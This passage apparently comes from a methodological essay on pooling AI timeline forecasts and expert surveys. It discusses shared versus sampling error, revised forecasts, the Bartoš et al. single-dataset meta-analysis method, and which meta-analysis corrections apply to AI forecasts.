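When a second economist repeats a regression on new data, averaging the two results reduces the error. A forecaster's new date for an AI milestone is usually a revision of their old one, so averaging the two does not reduce the error in the same way.

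Suppose two researchers each estimate a quantity from ten separate observations. If one observation has variance σ², each estimate has variance σ²/10 and their average has variance σ²/20. Now suppose one forecaster predicts a date from ten pieces of evidence, each as informative as one of those observations, and later predicts it again from the same ten plus ten more. The second forecast alone has variance σ²/20.

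The covariance between the two dates is also σ²/20. The formula for weighting two forecasts therefore gives the first date a weight of zero. Averaging the dates equally would give a variance of σ²/16, 25% larger than the variance of the second date alone.

Economists also publish revised estimates, for example by adding a few years to an earlier study's data. The analyst can then count the years that the two studies share. With forecasts, the analyst seldom knows how much of the old evidence a person still relies on, and has to assume that the person's newest forecast replaces the earlier ones.

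### Sampling error and shared error

A survey average has two kinds of error when it serves as a forecast. *Sampling error* arises because another set of respondents would have given somewhat different answers. *Shared error* is the part that all respondents have in common, for example because the question misled them or they all overlooked the same obstacle. If s is the standard deviation of the answers, n the number of respondents and b the typical size of the shared error, then

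typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n).

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the standard deviation (s) of researchers' answers about extinction risk was 23 percentage points. If their shared error (b) is 5 points, the typical error is 5.5 points with 100 respondents, 5.04 with the actual 1,321, and still about 5 with a million.

The published margin of error covers only the second term. It is an appropriate measure of uncertainty about what AI researchers think, provided that those who answered resemble those who didn't, but it is far too small as a measure of uncertainty about the size of the risk.

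A large database of model outputs has the same problem. Tol reports a standard error of $10/tC for the mean of the 2026 database. If that figure treats all 14,884 estimates as independent, treating only the 528 papers as independent would raise it to roughly $53/tC. Even the larger figure would not account for errors that economists share.

### Experts who all read the same evidence

Statisticians have recently worked out what to do when every estimate comes from the same data. In a *many-analysts study*, separate teams analyse one data set to see how much their choices affect the result. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, point out that another team adds another interpretation but no data. If each of K teams reports the standard error se, and the teams' results differ by a typical amount τ because of their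 choices, then

usual standard error = √[(se² + τ²)/K]

single-data-set standard error = √(se² + τ²/K).

Under the usual formula, √((se² + τ²)/k), the standard error of the pooled estimate falls towards zero as the number of teams, k, grows. Here se is each team's standard error and τ is the standard deviation between teams. If all the teams share the same sampling error, the formula becomes √(se² + τ²/k), and the result never falls below se. With se at 0.15 and τ at 0.10, the usual formula gives 0.057 for ten teams and 0.018 for a hundred, while the second gives 0.153 and 0.150.

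To apply the method, the analyst first estimates τ with an ordinary random-effects model, then gives each team a 1/K share of the information in the data by multiplying the team's sampling variance by K. A team that submits several results splits its share among them. The analyst then calculates the average with τ held fixed.

Bartoš and colleagues re-analysed a study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. A method for pooling analyses of a single data set gave an odds ratio of 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.39. A standard meta-analysis gave 1.27, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.35. The difference was more serious for 1,667 analyses of how digital technology affects teenagers' well-being. Both methods put the association at −0.01, but the single-data-set interval ran from −0.03 to 0.01, which is compatible with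 no association, while the standard interval ran from −0.011 to −0.009, which made the evidence for an association appear overwhelming.

The method is a special case of the earlier formula for correlated errors. All the teams share the data's error, so the correlation between two teams' errors is se²/(se² + τ²), or 0.69 in the numerical example. At that correlation, the estimates from any number of teams together carry less information than 1.45 independent estimates.

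The method of Bartoš and colleagues, though not designed for forecasts, describes a useful limiting case in which all AI experts read the same papers, benchmark scores and company announcements, and differ only in how they interpret them. Here se is the error that even a careful reader would make from the public evidence, and τ is how much the readers differ. In the invented example, the four authors' mean dates have a standard deviation of 12.4 years. If se is ten years, the standard error of their average is 11.8 years instead of 6.2. Forty such authors would reduce it to 10.2 years, and no number of authors could bring it below ten.

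No forecaster reports a standard error. An expert's own range is a possible substitute. If someone gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2080, and we treat the distribution as roughly normal, the implied standard deviation is about 20 years. Experts' ranges are often too narrow, so a figure based on them would probably be too low.

Real experts also differ from the limiting case in two ways, with opposite effects. Some have private evidence, such as researchers who have used unreleased models, and each of them adds information that the method ignores. The method also requires analysts to work independently, but AI forecasters read and argue with one another, so their interpretations can be wrong in the same direction. Adding forecasters will not average out this shared error. The formula's upper limit on the standard error is therefore guaranteed for teams that work separately on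 one data set, but not for a community of forecasters.

The method also requires everyone to answer the same question. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that several peaks in the results may be a sign that analysts interpreted the task differently. Several peaks in a collection of predicted AI dates could likewise be a sign that forecasters used different definitions.

### What carries over to AI forecasts

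| Correction | Use for AI forecasts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate per author | Carries over | The newest answer usually replaces older ones |
| Equal weight for each study | Needs changing | A study may be one remark or a survey of thousands |
| Equal weight for each author | Carries over | It needs only names and dates |
| Leaving out one author at a time | Carries over | It needs no standard errors |
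| Cluster-robust standard errors | Carry over | They allow any weights, but miss errors common to all authors |
| Multilevel models | Need changing | Repeated dates are revisions, not separate draws |
| Co-author networks | Need changing | Many forecasters are linked in other ways |
| Weights for overlapping samples | Mostly fail | Only forecasts from data series have observations to count |
| Precision weights | Fail | They favour early dates and overconfident people |
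| Funnel plots and selection models | Fail | Statistical significance does not decide which forecasts appear |
| Sample size in place of precision | Fails | It measures recruitment, not knowledge |
| Citation tests | Need changing | They work only for written forecasts with references |
| Single-data-set method | Needs changing | The analyst has to judge how far the evidence could mislead |
| Performance weighting | Needs changing | Only short-range questions have answers in time |

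Cluster-robust standard errors also work for AI forecasts because they don't rely on reported precision. The traditional formula can be badly wrong unless the weights are 1 divided by the variance. *robumeta* (2015), which describes software for the robust method, concludes that the choice of weights affects only efficiency. For forecasts, that is true only if prolific and occasional forecasters expect the same date on average.

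Once the analyst has removed outdated forecasts, most people have one date for each question. A multilevel model that groups forecasts by author then gives these people equal weight, as author weighting does, so it adds little. Grouping people by laboratory or forecasting team is more useful, because the model can then estimate how similar colleagues' forecasts are.

Co-author networks also miss some links between forecasters. Two employees of one AI company may see the same internal results and have the same financial interest in rapid progress, even if they have never written a paper together. A compiler could record each person's employer, funder, forecasting platform and cited forecasts, and treat two people as more closely linked the more of these they share. Nobody has calibrated such a scale against forecast errors, so the analyst should report the average under several plausible groupings.
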